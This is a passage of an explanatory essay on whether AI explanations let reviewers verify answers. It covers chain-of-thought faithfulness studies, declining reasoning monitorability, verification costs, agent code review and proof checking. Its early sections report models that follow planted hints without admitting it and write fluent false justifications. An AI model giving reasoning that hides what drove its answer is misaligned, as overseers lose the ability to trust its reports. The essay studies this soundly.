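2. Pick another option at random, say D, and add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D".
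3. Run the model again and save its written reasoning and its answer.
4. Keep the case only if the answer has changed to D. Since only the hint changed, it very probably caused the switch.
5. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Another language model usually does the checking.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023. They biased prompts, for example by arranging the sample answers in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. Young (2026) writes in *Lie to Me* that the biases systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

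In April 2025 Anthropic published a similar test of two reasoning models, using six types of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. Young notes that written reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so the models weren't simply running out of space.

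The Anthropic researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote fluent but false arguments for the wrong answers. A reviewer reading these arguments would have seen no sign that the hints had caused the mistakes.

Reasoning models still did better than earlier models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a planted cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test, so these percentages depend heavily on the choice of hints and questions and do not measure a general rate of honesty.

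Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found low rates of unfaithful reasoning on questions without them.

### Newer models, and the text that users see

Young repeated Anthropic's test in 2026 on 12 reasoning models with public weights. The 498 questions ranged from undergraduate subjects to graduate-level science, and the hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate of acknowledging the hint, at 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest, at 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints claiming that they had previously given the suggested answer, doing so 35.5% of the time.

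The best of these scores are much higher than the 2025 ones, but it is hard to decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. When Young applied three methods to the same cases, the overall acknowledgment rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the professor hints, two of the methods agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

The type of hint can greatly affect how often a model acknowledges it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A reviewer who saw the model acknowledge a harmful hint would be wrong to conclude that it generally acknowledges hints.

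A reasoning model first writes its reasoning, often thousands of tokens long, and then its answer, which may include a short explanation. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, and searched both the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, 93% of the reasoning texts contained such a word, but none of its 819 answers did.

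A keyword search is a crude way to detect acknowledgements. One of the keywords for hints about earlier answers was "consistent", so a physics answer that was "consistent with Newton's laws" would count as an acknowledgement. A model can also mention a hint without admitting that it decided the answer. For example, it can write "the professor suggests D, but let me check" and then argue its way to D anyway. For professor hints, a keyword such as "professor" or "expert" appeared in at least one of the texts in nearly 98% of cases, but the AI judge in Young's other study found an acknowledgement in only 53.9%.

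Even so, the gap between a model's reasoning and its answer matters to a reviewer, who may see only the answer when working with the product alone. OpenAI hid the written reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview. According to Pachocki, this was mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look acceptable, and secondarily to stop competitors from training on it. The hidden reasoning is probably more candid because nobody polishes it for users.

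### Answers settled before the writing ends

In the example with 31, a researcher could tell which kind of text the model had written by checking whether it had settled on the answer before it started writing. Young describes two 2026 studies that looked for this in real models. Boppana and colleagues read a model's likely answer from its activations while it was still writing, using probes, the small classifiers that other researchers used to read an Othello board. They found that models often commit to an answer early but keep writing out reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that the text's influence on the answer declines over roughly the last fifth of a chain of thought.

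If that is typical, the final paragraph, which defends the conclusion most neatly, may be the least informative part. But a probe shows only that the answer was already predictable. A model could lean towards D and then use the rest of the text to check it, ready to change its answer. In cases where the check confirmed D, the probe would give much the same result.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure the mismatch more finely. For every written step, they work out which earlier steps it logically needs. They then measure how much the model's choice of that step depended on the needed steps, and how much it depended on other parts of the text. Simplified to a single answer, the two quantities are

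faithful part = log₂ [ p(answer | question, needed steps) / p(answer | question) ]

unfaithful part = log₂ [ p(answer | question, all steps) / p(answer | question, needed steps) ]

Suppose the model gives 31 a probability of 0.2 from the question alone, 0.6 when it can also read the step "5", and 0.9 when it can read the whole text. The rest of the text includes the remark "the customer expected about 30", which no step of the calculation uses. The faithful part of the text's effect is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits and the unfaithful part is log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 bits. So about 27% of the effect came from something the argument did not present as a reason.

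On mathematical and multi-step questions, a high unfaithful share was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but not consistently with whether the answer was correct. A reviewer who confirms that an answer is correct therefore learns very little about whether the written steps produced it.

### Leaving a cause out

In work presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava object to the last step of the hint test. A network's calculations are spread over many components, and an explanation a few sentences long has to leave most of them out. An explanation that omits the professor may therefore be incomplete without being false.

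They first reproduced the usual result on three fairly small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then tested whether the reasoning in those cases affected the answer. In one test they replaced the whole text with three dots, which changed the answer in over 20% of the cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting. In another test they made a model unlearn single reasoning steps. For one of the models, at least half of the texts they could test contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

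Their most informative test separates two routes by which a hint can act. It can influence the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer:

direct effect = p(D | question with hint, old reasoning) − p(D | question, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(D | question, new reasoning) − p(D | question, old reasoning)

The old reasoning is what the model wrote without seeing the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote after seeing the hint but without mentioning it. Suppose the model gives D a probability of 0.10 when it sees the plain question and the old reasoning. If adding the hint raises this to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If replacing the old reasoning with the new, without adding the hint, raises it from 0.10 to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25, even though nothing the model reads mentions the professor. For professor hints, the three models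 showed an indirect effect on every set of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect.

So the reasoning in these texts did help produce the answer, contrary to the claim that written reasoning is just a story told afterwards. But this doesn't help a reviewer much, because the hint shaped the reasoning and a reader sees only the reasoning. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how this can happen without any visible error. A model makes many small choices as it writes, and hidden information can nudge them while the text still sounds plausible. If a question has two reasonable readings, for example, the hint might tip the model towards the one that leads to D.

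Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models often would mention the hint if they had more chances. They ran each question 128 times and calculated the probability that at least one text out of k would mention it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If 2 of 10 runs mention the hint, the score is 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.78 at k = 5. With professor hints, one model reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, but the other two stayed below 0.5.

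I'm cautious about this result because the score can't fall as k grows. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its runs would also reach 0.89 at k = 16.

Zaman and Srivastava put more weight on the contrast between hints, because the score barely rose for the three small models when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares. But a model that occasionally mentions professors and almost never mentions metadata would produce the same contrast. In any case, a reviewer normally gets only one text rather than sixteen.

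The AI judge in this study was also inaccurate. Compared with human labels, it found only 31% of the mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The researchers therefore repeated the first two tests using only texts that contained no hint words, and the findings held.

### Steps a model cannot skip

In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, which treats written reasoning as a scratchpad rather than an account of what influenced the answer. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is D" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint in the text. But a hint that takes several steps to decipher should leave traces, because the model needs the scratchpad to use it.

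To test this, METR collected mathematics problems that the models got wrong in all ten attempts, with whole-number answers that are hard to guess. It then added clues to the prompts. One clue was an email exchange containing a riddle about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, followed by the remark that adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer. The model has to work out 3 + 8 = 11 and then 11 + 4 = 15. A model that answered the hard problem correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

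METR measured how often each model could solve each clue without writing out any steps. The three clues it copied from Anthropic's earlier tests, including the professor clue, were trivial for every model. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written steps, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

That result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness. METR illustrates it with an invented text in which a model deciphers the clue "7 + 8 * 2" but claims to have seen the multiplication in a dream. The text counts as faithful in the relaxed sense because it includes every step from clue to answer, but a reviewer who followed the arithmetic could still be wrong about where the numbers came from. Under the strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, models were unreliable even when the clues were complex.

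METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the problem, the reasoning and the answer without the clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that hadn't. It did nearly as well with trivial clues, presumably because reasoning that reaches the answer to a very hard problem without solving it looks odd. So reasoning can show that something is wrong without explaining what the model did.

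These were mathematics problems with a single correct number as the answer, and METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably. For a judgement about a loan or a patient, it is rarely as obvious how much work the written reasoning should show.

### Models that need to write less

METR's finding depends on models needing written reasoning, and they need it less than they used to. Researchers from several AI companies warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that written reasoning was a useful but possibly fragile way to oversee models. Pachocki, a co-author, wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's models had become much smarter even without it.

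OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) identifies two causes. One is a better base model, which is the model after it has learned to predict text but before further training. Researchers measure its quality by perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. Perplexity is 10 if the model gives every correct next token a probability of one tenth, and 5 if it gives each a probability of one fifth. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity can do more without written steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers more evidence for this relationship.

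The other cause is architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that part of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September, uses a looped transformer, a design also called recurrent depth. An ordinary language model passes the text through each layer once for every new token, while a looped model runs some layers several times with the same weights. A ten-layer model that runs its middle four layers three times does 18 layers' worth of calculation before each token.

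If the small model that could do two calculations in a row runs its layers twice, it can do four, and go from 4 to 31 without writing down an intermediate result. The 5 still exists somewhere in its activations, but it no longer appears in the text. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* similarly describes the model doing more thinking before each token, so that the written reasoning can become sparser.

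It isn't clear how much of the decline comes from looping. Gizmodo reported that Pachocki called the coverage "confused" but did not deny that Astra uses recurrent depth. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, questions whether looping hides written reasoning. An ordinary model with more layers could also do more between tokens, so looping is better understood as a more efficient way to add depth than as a new way to hide reasoning. Complex tasks still seem to require written reasoning. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra still has difficulty keeping the reasoning for such tasks out of its text, but calls the overall decline serious.

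OpenAI's November study also found that some kinds of training make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI calls both this control and the ability to work without written steps imperfect proxies, but expects them to make written reasoning less useful for oversight as models improve.

Developers can make a model's written reasoning more informative, but with tradeoffs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found in December 2025 that longer reasoning is more informative, and that developers can use a smaller model that writes more in place of a larger one. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This training made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. However, a story written to fit an answer is also informative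 about that answer, so this reward alone can't guarantee that the text describes how the model reached its answer.

### What a reviewer can infer

Suppose the bank replaces its fraud check with a language model, and the reviewer reads that the model flagged the Lisbon payment because the card and the phone were in different countries. The reviewer can treat this as a proposed justification, check both locations in the file, and decide whether the mismatch is a good reason to stop a payment. This works whether or not the explanation is faithful, and it may save some effort, but a convincing rationale can also mislead the reviewer.

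The reviewer can't yet write "the model flagged the payment because the phone was at home". To support that claim, someone would have to change the phone's location in the file, let the model write new reasoning and see whether the flag disappears. The test should be run several times, since language models can give different answers to the same prompt. If the model still flags the payment every time, it didn't need the stated reason to do so.

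A factor's absence from the written reasoning is even weaker evidence. If the text doesn't mention the customer's foreign surname, the reviewer can't conclude that the surname had no influence. In the hint tests on reasoning models, average omission rates for hints that had changed the answer ranged from about 10% to 75%. Here too, the bank can test whether the surname mattered by changing only the surname and running the model again.

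Written reasoning deserves more trust as an explanation when it works through a long calculation. If the model had to combine forty transactions to find a pattern, and the text works through them, the answer probably depended on some of those steps, and the reviewer can look for the one where the model went wrong. If the text gives a correct total without showing the working, the model may have calculated it internally or copied it from somewhere in the file. The reviewer can check the total against the transactions, but can't tell from the text where the model got it.

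## When a reviewer has to solve the case again

A reviewer who checks a model's total against forty transactions has to add them up, which is the work the model was meant to do. Step 5 of the argument is the general claim that nothing supplied with an output shortens this work, so the reviewer must always reason from scratch. Fok and Weld's theory of when this is true is that an explanation helps a person decide a case only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They limit the theory to decisions about single cases, and accept that explanations that don't help with verification can still help engineers debug a model.

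### A path through a maze

Their main example is a program that reports whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the program prints only "yes", a person can trust it, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the path, the person can trace the line and check that it never crosses a wall. That takes far less time than searching for a path, and the person has to solve only the mazes where the drawn path fails the check.

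The drawn path is a certificate, which Fok and Weld compare with the certificates for NP-complete problems, a family of hard computing problems. One such problem is to give each point in a network one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. With 50 points there are 3⁵⁰ possible colourings, or about 7 × 10²³. Clever methods don't have to try them all, but the search can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. A finished colouring is the certificate, and if the network has 100 lines, checking it means looking at 100 lines.

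Both certificates can prove only a "yes". A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution, since another path may exist. In a flat maze with its entrance and exit on the outer edge, a program could prove a "no" by colouring an unbroken wall that separates them.

A path through a maze doesn't show how a program found it, but a reviewer can check it the same way whether the program tried every corridor or learned from a million other mazes. Fok and Weld therefore argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's usefulness for verification matters more than its faithfulness.

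In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) gave mazes to 340 people. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them real, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever its answer was wrong. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, seeing the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the path accepted wrong answers less often.

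The researchers explain this by comparing the effort involved. A small maze is easy to solve anyway, so the path saves little effort, while a large one is so tedious that people without a path tend to accept whatever the AI suggests. When the researchers wrote the same path out in words ("left, up, right"), it helped no more than the bare answer, because people had to map each word onto the maze. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. How useful a route is as a certificate therefore depends on how hard it is to check.

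### When one path is not enough

In Fok and Weld's next example, the program must name the maze exit with the shortest path from the start. Suppose there are three exits, and the program names exit A and draws a 40-step path to it. The person can confirm that the path is legal and count the steps, but exit B might be only 35 steps away. To rule that out, the person has to search for the other routes, which is most of the original task. Fok and Weld conjecture that this explanation would not help, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would.

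Their solution works only if each path is the shortest to its exit. In a maze without loops, every exit has only one route that doesn't double back, so it's enough to check that the three paths are legal. In a maze with loops, the program might have missed a shortcut to B, and the drawing wouldn't show it. A complete certificate is possible here too. The program could write a number in every square, starting from 0 at the entrance, so that the numbers in open neighbouring squares never differ by more than 1. Nobody could then reach a square marked 52 in fewer than 52 steps. But a person would find it miserable to check all 2,500 numbers in a maze of 50 by 50 squares, though a computer could do it quickly.

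Many professional decisions resemble the question about the shortest path. A doctor reviewing a recommended antibiotic needs to know both that it would work and that it is better than the alternatives. Similarly, a lender choosing the ten best applicants needs to know that they are better than the ones it turned down.

### Bad answers with good reasons, and good answers with bad ones

Fok and Weld give two reasons why listing or highlighting the inputs that influenced an answer rarely helps people verify it.

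They call one failure "plausible but wrong". In their example, a model labels a film review as positive and highlights phrases praising the special effects and the theme. Such praise is a sensible reason to call a review positive, so the highlights look reassuring. But the writer later calls the film terrible. A person can discover this only by reading the rest of the review, and then no longer needs the highlights.

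Highlighting works much better for some other questions. If a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. One sentence isn't enough for a film review, because the opinion can change at any point.

The other failure is "right for the wrong reason". Suppose a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark on the scan that lies outside the lung. The doctor can see that this is a bad reason, but the patient may still have cancer, so rejecting the diagnosis could be a mistake. A more careful doctor treats the diagnosis as unsupported and reads the scan from scratch, so the model has saved no time. Similarly, the highlighted snow gave the students a good reason to distrust the wolf classifier, but it didn't help them decide whether a particular animal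 was a wolf.

Fok and Weld tested their theory against published experiments. Their table has 29 entries, each for one task in one study, and records whether the explanations allowed verification and whether they led to complementary performance. Performance is complementary when the person and the model together beat either alone. In 21 entries, including predictions of new offences, loan decisions and fraud detection, the explanations did neither. In three more, the team did beat both, but so did teams in which people saw only the model's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing. In the remaining five, the explanations allowed verification and performance was complementary. These were the maze experiment and four kinds of question answering, two of which let people question the model interactively.

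No entry contradicts the theory, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public. The five successes also involved different tasks from most of the failures, so something else about those tasks might explain part of the pattern. The maze experiments are better evidence, because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how much effort checking took while keeping the task the same. More recently, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also supports the theory. It found that AI suggestions improved people's judgement when they made verification easier, for example by narrowing a long text to one specific hypothesis.

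### The reviewer who already knows the answer

Relins and Birks apply a similar idea to police forces that adopt general-purpose AI, meaning language models that staff can prompt to do almost any task. A force might use one to summarise witness statements or to assess the risk in a report of domestic abuse. The model produces a fluent analysis of the kind an officer would otherwise have written. To find an error in it, a reviewer must already know the right analysis or derive it. If the reviewer can do that, the tool is redundant, and if not, the reviewer can't check its output. Relins and Birks conclude that a force can't have both the time savings of automation and the safety of real human review.

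They contrast this with narrow tools, which do one defined task and output something like a risk score. The officer doesn't have to check how the tool works. Developers have measured its error rate, and the officer combines the score with facts about the situation that the tool didn't have.

The dilemma doesn't hold in general, because it treats being able to solve a case as having already solved it. Someone who could solve a large maze in half an hour still saves most of that time by checking a drawn path instead. The other half of the dilemma also fails for mazes, since someone who would have given up on solving one can still see whether a drawn path crosses a wall.

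It is much more convincing for the tasks Relins and Birks have in mind. Suppose a model summarises twelve witness statements and omits that one witness saw a second car. Every sentence in the summary may still be true. To find the omission, the reviewer has to read the statements and judge what matters in them, which is nearly all the work of writing a summary.

Their contrast with narrow tools also needs a qualification, because most of the 21 failures in Fok and Weld's table involved such tools. People may still use a score badly even when it is simple and has a known error rate. However, in the setting Fok and Weld define, the person decides from the features of the case, the model's recommendation and perhaps an explanation. An officer who knows something the tool doesn't is in a better position than that person.

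Relins and Birks recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers develop ways to evaluate it for specific police tasks.

### What checking costs

How much time a reviewer saves depends on three quantities. Let s be the time the reviewer needs to solve a case alone, v the time needed to check the model's answer, and p the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The reviewer spends v on every case and a further s on each wrong one, so the average is v + p·s. Dividing by s gives the cost as a share of the unaided work:

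v/s + p

Suppose a case takes 30 minutes to solve and 3 minutes to check, and the model is wrong 10% of the time. The cost is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 of the unaided work, so 100 cases take 10 hours instead of 50. Here are the hours for 100 such cases with other values:

| Time to check one answer | 10% of answers wrong | 1% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 10 | 5.5 |
| 15 minutes | 30 | 25.5 |
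| 27 minutes | 50 | 45.5 |
| 30 minutes | 55 | 50.5 |

When checking a case takes as long as solving it, the reviewer saves no time. The bottom row is slightly above 50 because the formula adds another solution after every error, but a reviewer who checks by solving the case already has the right answer, so the true figure is 50. A much better model also helps little when checking is slow. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% almost halves the work in the top row but reduces it by only 15% in the second.

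A model can improve accuracy without saving time. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies images with 80% accuracy alone and works with a model that is right only 10% of the time, but whose correct answers are easy to recognise. Together they get 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right. But the person still has to classify 90% of the images (p = 0.9), so the model saves time only if checking an answer takes less than a tenth as long as classifying an image.

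Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, measured these quantities for office work. GDPval is OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as legal documents and sales forecasts. On the 220 tasks they analysed, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the task and 109 to review a model's version, so v/s was 0.27. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its work to a human expert's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes everything else, the average is

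4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With the older GPT-4o, whose work graders preferred only 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been slower than without AI, at 0.87 times the speed.

It is harsh to assume that the expert redoes all the other work. When experts re-examined a sample of the work that had lost to a human's, they most often rated it acceptable but weaker, and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only that share, the speed-up would be about 2.2. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing even a perfect model's work. As Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages*, that limits the speed-up to 404/109, or about 3.7, unless people find a faster way to review.

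All these sums assume that the reviewer catches every error. Lijo instead treats checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an error within v minutes is

1 − e^(−v/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, a 3-minute check catches only 45% of errors. In the example with 100 cases and 10 wrong answers, five or six of them get through. The reviewer also finishes in a little over 7 hours instead of 10, because nobody spends time correcting the errors that nobody found. A manager who looked only at the clock would prefer this reviewer.

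### Checking a sample

A reviewer might avoid most of this work by checking only some cases. If 1% of a model's answers were wrong, the chance that 299 randomly chosen answers were all right would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So 299 random checks that find no errors are reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 1%. Lijo's rule of thumb is that it takes about 3/q such checks to show that an error rate is below q.

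Even if somebody has to solve each of those 299 cases from scratch, at 30 minutes each, the work takes about 150 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for an organisation that solves all 10,000 such cases in a year. Sampling therefore weakens the argument considerably, because somebody has to reason from scratch in only about 3% of cases.

The organisation learns the error rate from the sample, but not which of the remaining answers are wrong. If the rate is just under 1%, up to 100 of the 10,000 answers could still be wrong. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that a good record can count as evidence that a person and an AI system together form a reliable process, which gives people some justification for relying on its predictions. But if a customer asks why the bank refused a particular payment, saying that the system is right 99% of the time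 gives them a reason to trust the refusal without explaining it. Fok and Weld add that a person who always defers to the model because of its record can never do better than the model.

The sample must also match the work, so a bank needs a new one when it changes its fraud model or starts serving a new group of customers. This is a bigger problem for general-purpose AI, because a police officer can create a new task in a minute by writing a new prompt, and Relins and Birks argue that a force can learn little about one task from results on another.

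Knowing the real error rate can greatly affect how carefully a reviewer checks. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, so the result may not carry over to people. The reviewer could look up figures in company accounts to check short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. It caught every error when told the true rate, but when told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing for 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

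### Cited passages

A model can also supply a partial certificate, which makes some errors easy to find and leaves others as hard to find as before. The most common kind is a citation. If every sentence in the summary of witness statements links to the passage it came from, the officer can quickly check each sentence. But the links won't help the officer notice that the summary leaves out the second car, because they only cover what the summary includes.

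The effort of checking a legal brief depends on what the reviewer needs to confirm. Courts have punished lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases an AI had invented. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) reports that lawyers now check AI-written briefs before filing because the consequences of skipping the check are worse than the effort of doing it. A lawyer can check in a minute whether a case exists, but has to read it to find out whether it supports the point. To be confident that no other case contradicts it, the lawyer has to do the legal research, which is the same difficulty as in the shortest-path problem.

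### An evidence pack that comes second

*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool that evaluates documents such as grant proposals and research papers against a list of criteria. For each criterion, the tool provides an "explanation pack" containing its justification, excerpts from the document and links to the relevant rules. The pack is meant to let reviewers verify the tool's claims without repeating the whole evaluation.

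However, DOCUEVAL requires reviewers to complete their own evaluation before they see the tool's. They have already solved the case when the pack arrives, so reading it is extra work. If the evaluation takes 30 minutes and reading the pack takes 3, 100 documents take 55 hours instead of 50. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the tool on one simulated review of a research paper and don't report how long any reviewer took, so there is no evidence yet that the packs save time.

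The rule has a good purpose, which is to stop reviewers from simply agreeing with the tool. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics behind this concern for AI systems that write and test software. Let b be the chance that the maker gets a case wrong and t the chance that the checker misses the error. Both vary from case to case, and the chance that an error gets through is

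average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the model and the reviewer have trouble with the same cases. Suppose half of all documents are easy. The model errs on 2% of these, and the reviewer misses 10% of its errors. On the hard half, the model errs on 18% and the reviewer misses 50% of its errors. The average rates across the two halves are 10% and 30%, so someone who treated them as independent would expect 3% of documents to go out with an error. The actual figure is 4.6%, because most of the model's errors are in documents where the reviewer is also more likely to miss them.

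Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. DOCUEVAL's rule protects that independence but gives up the time savings, as Relins and Birks would predict. An organisation that uses it gets a second opinion on each document, which may well be worth the extra three minutes for an important grant.

### Facts the model does not have

Reviewers can sometimes correct a model without repeating any of its work. If the bank's reviewer finds a note that the Lisbon customer had reported leaving the phone at home, the reviewer can release the payment in seconds. The network did not have the note, so studying its calculation would not help.

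Fok and Weld's example is a camera that sets its own exposure. It usually does well but can go wrong in unusual scenes, such as snowy landscapes, where experienced photographers override it. They only need to recognise the kind of scene in which the camera is unreliable, rather than recalculate the exposure for every picture.

This is the best reply to the claim that a reviewer always has to start again, and it fits the role that Relins and Birks give to people who work with narrow tools. But it catches only some errors. If the model had all the relevant facts and weighed them badly, a reviewer with no further facts has to judge the case again. An organisation can also accidentally remove the advantage by giving reviewers only the information the model had, or too little time to phone anyone.

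### How developers review an AI's code

Software developers now face this problem every day, because AI agents write code much faster than people can read it. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026), one of the five practitioners interviewed estimated that reviewing an AI's code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. That makes review the bottleneck, though it doesn't mean that review takes longer than writing the code by hand. Another practitioner described some of the results as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why".

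*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers found it harder to understand code they had not written. When they asked an agent to fix a problem, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else. In the formula, this means v counts several times for a single case.

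Most of them therefore relied on shortcuts. They reviewed the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. Several treated passing tests as proof the code was correct. When an agent used a programming library they didn't know, some trusted it, which is an example of the second half of Relins and Birks' dilemma.

Tests are the most useful of these shortcuts, because a computer can run thousands of them in seconds and repeat them after every fix. But they are partial certificates, since they cover only the situations somebody thought of. Both of the bank's fraud networks, the counting one and the comparing one, would pass a test of the four ordinary payments, even though they disagree when both locations are uncertain. If the agent writes the tests as well as the code, it may overlook the same situations in both. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues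 that people must take full responsibility for the tests, and that if the tests were guaranteed to capture the requirements, nobody would need to read the code.

Stolze and Strässle found teams writing more detailed specifications before the agent starts and turning recurring review comments into automatic rules that block any code that breaks them. One interviewee estimated that two thirds of the time now goes into refining the specification. Checking takes less effort because people have done some of the thinking in advance and can reuse a rule for every later change. The interviewees still wanted a person to judge questions they could not turn into rules, such as whether the design would be easy to maintain.

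In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Duma and colleagues found that 61.4% of agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) had no record of human review. Some of those changes were probably trivial, and developers may have checked others without leaving a record. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that gaps in review will grow because the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it, which gives organisations a reason to use unchecked results.

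One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues still reads and approves every line of serious software, because coworkers make decisions in meetings that depend on the developer knowing exactly how the code works. Passing tests would be some evidence that the code works, but would not enable the developer to answer coworkers' questions.

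## When people can explain an answer that an AI found

In mathematics, an AI's answer can come with a formal proof, which is much stronger than a set of passing tests because it covers every case. A computer can check the proof, and people can sometimes study it until they understand why the answer is true. Mathematics therefore provides some of the best evidence against the claim that a reviewer must always start from scratch.

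### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A Lean proof spells out every step in enough detail for a computer to confirm that it follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. A small core program, the kernel, does the final check. De Moura (2026) adds in the talk *Lean* that people can export a proof and check it independently. The proof is a certificate for the theorem, like the path drawn through a maze.

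But a certificate doesn't have to be an explanation. Suppose someone wants to prove that the bank's counting network and comparing network agree on the four ordinary payments. One proof calculates both outputs in all four cases. Another starts from the fact that the counting network outputs 1 exactly when the two inputs add up to 1, while the comparing network outputs 1 exactly when they differ. Since each input is either 0 or 1, they add up to 1 exactly when they differ, so the networks agree.

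Lean would accept either proof, but only the second shows why the networks agree. It also shows why they disagree when both locations are entered as 0.5, since the inputs then add up to 1 but are equal.

Lean can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof that passed the check because of a bug that Lean's developers have since fixed. A second, independent checker reduces this risk.

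People also have to make sure the computer checked the right statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because it allows zeros and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a statement but would reject any attempt to prove it.

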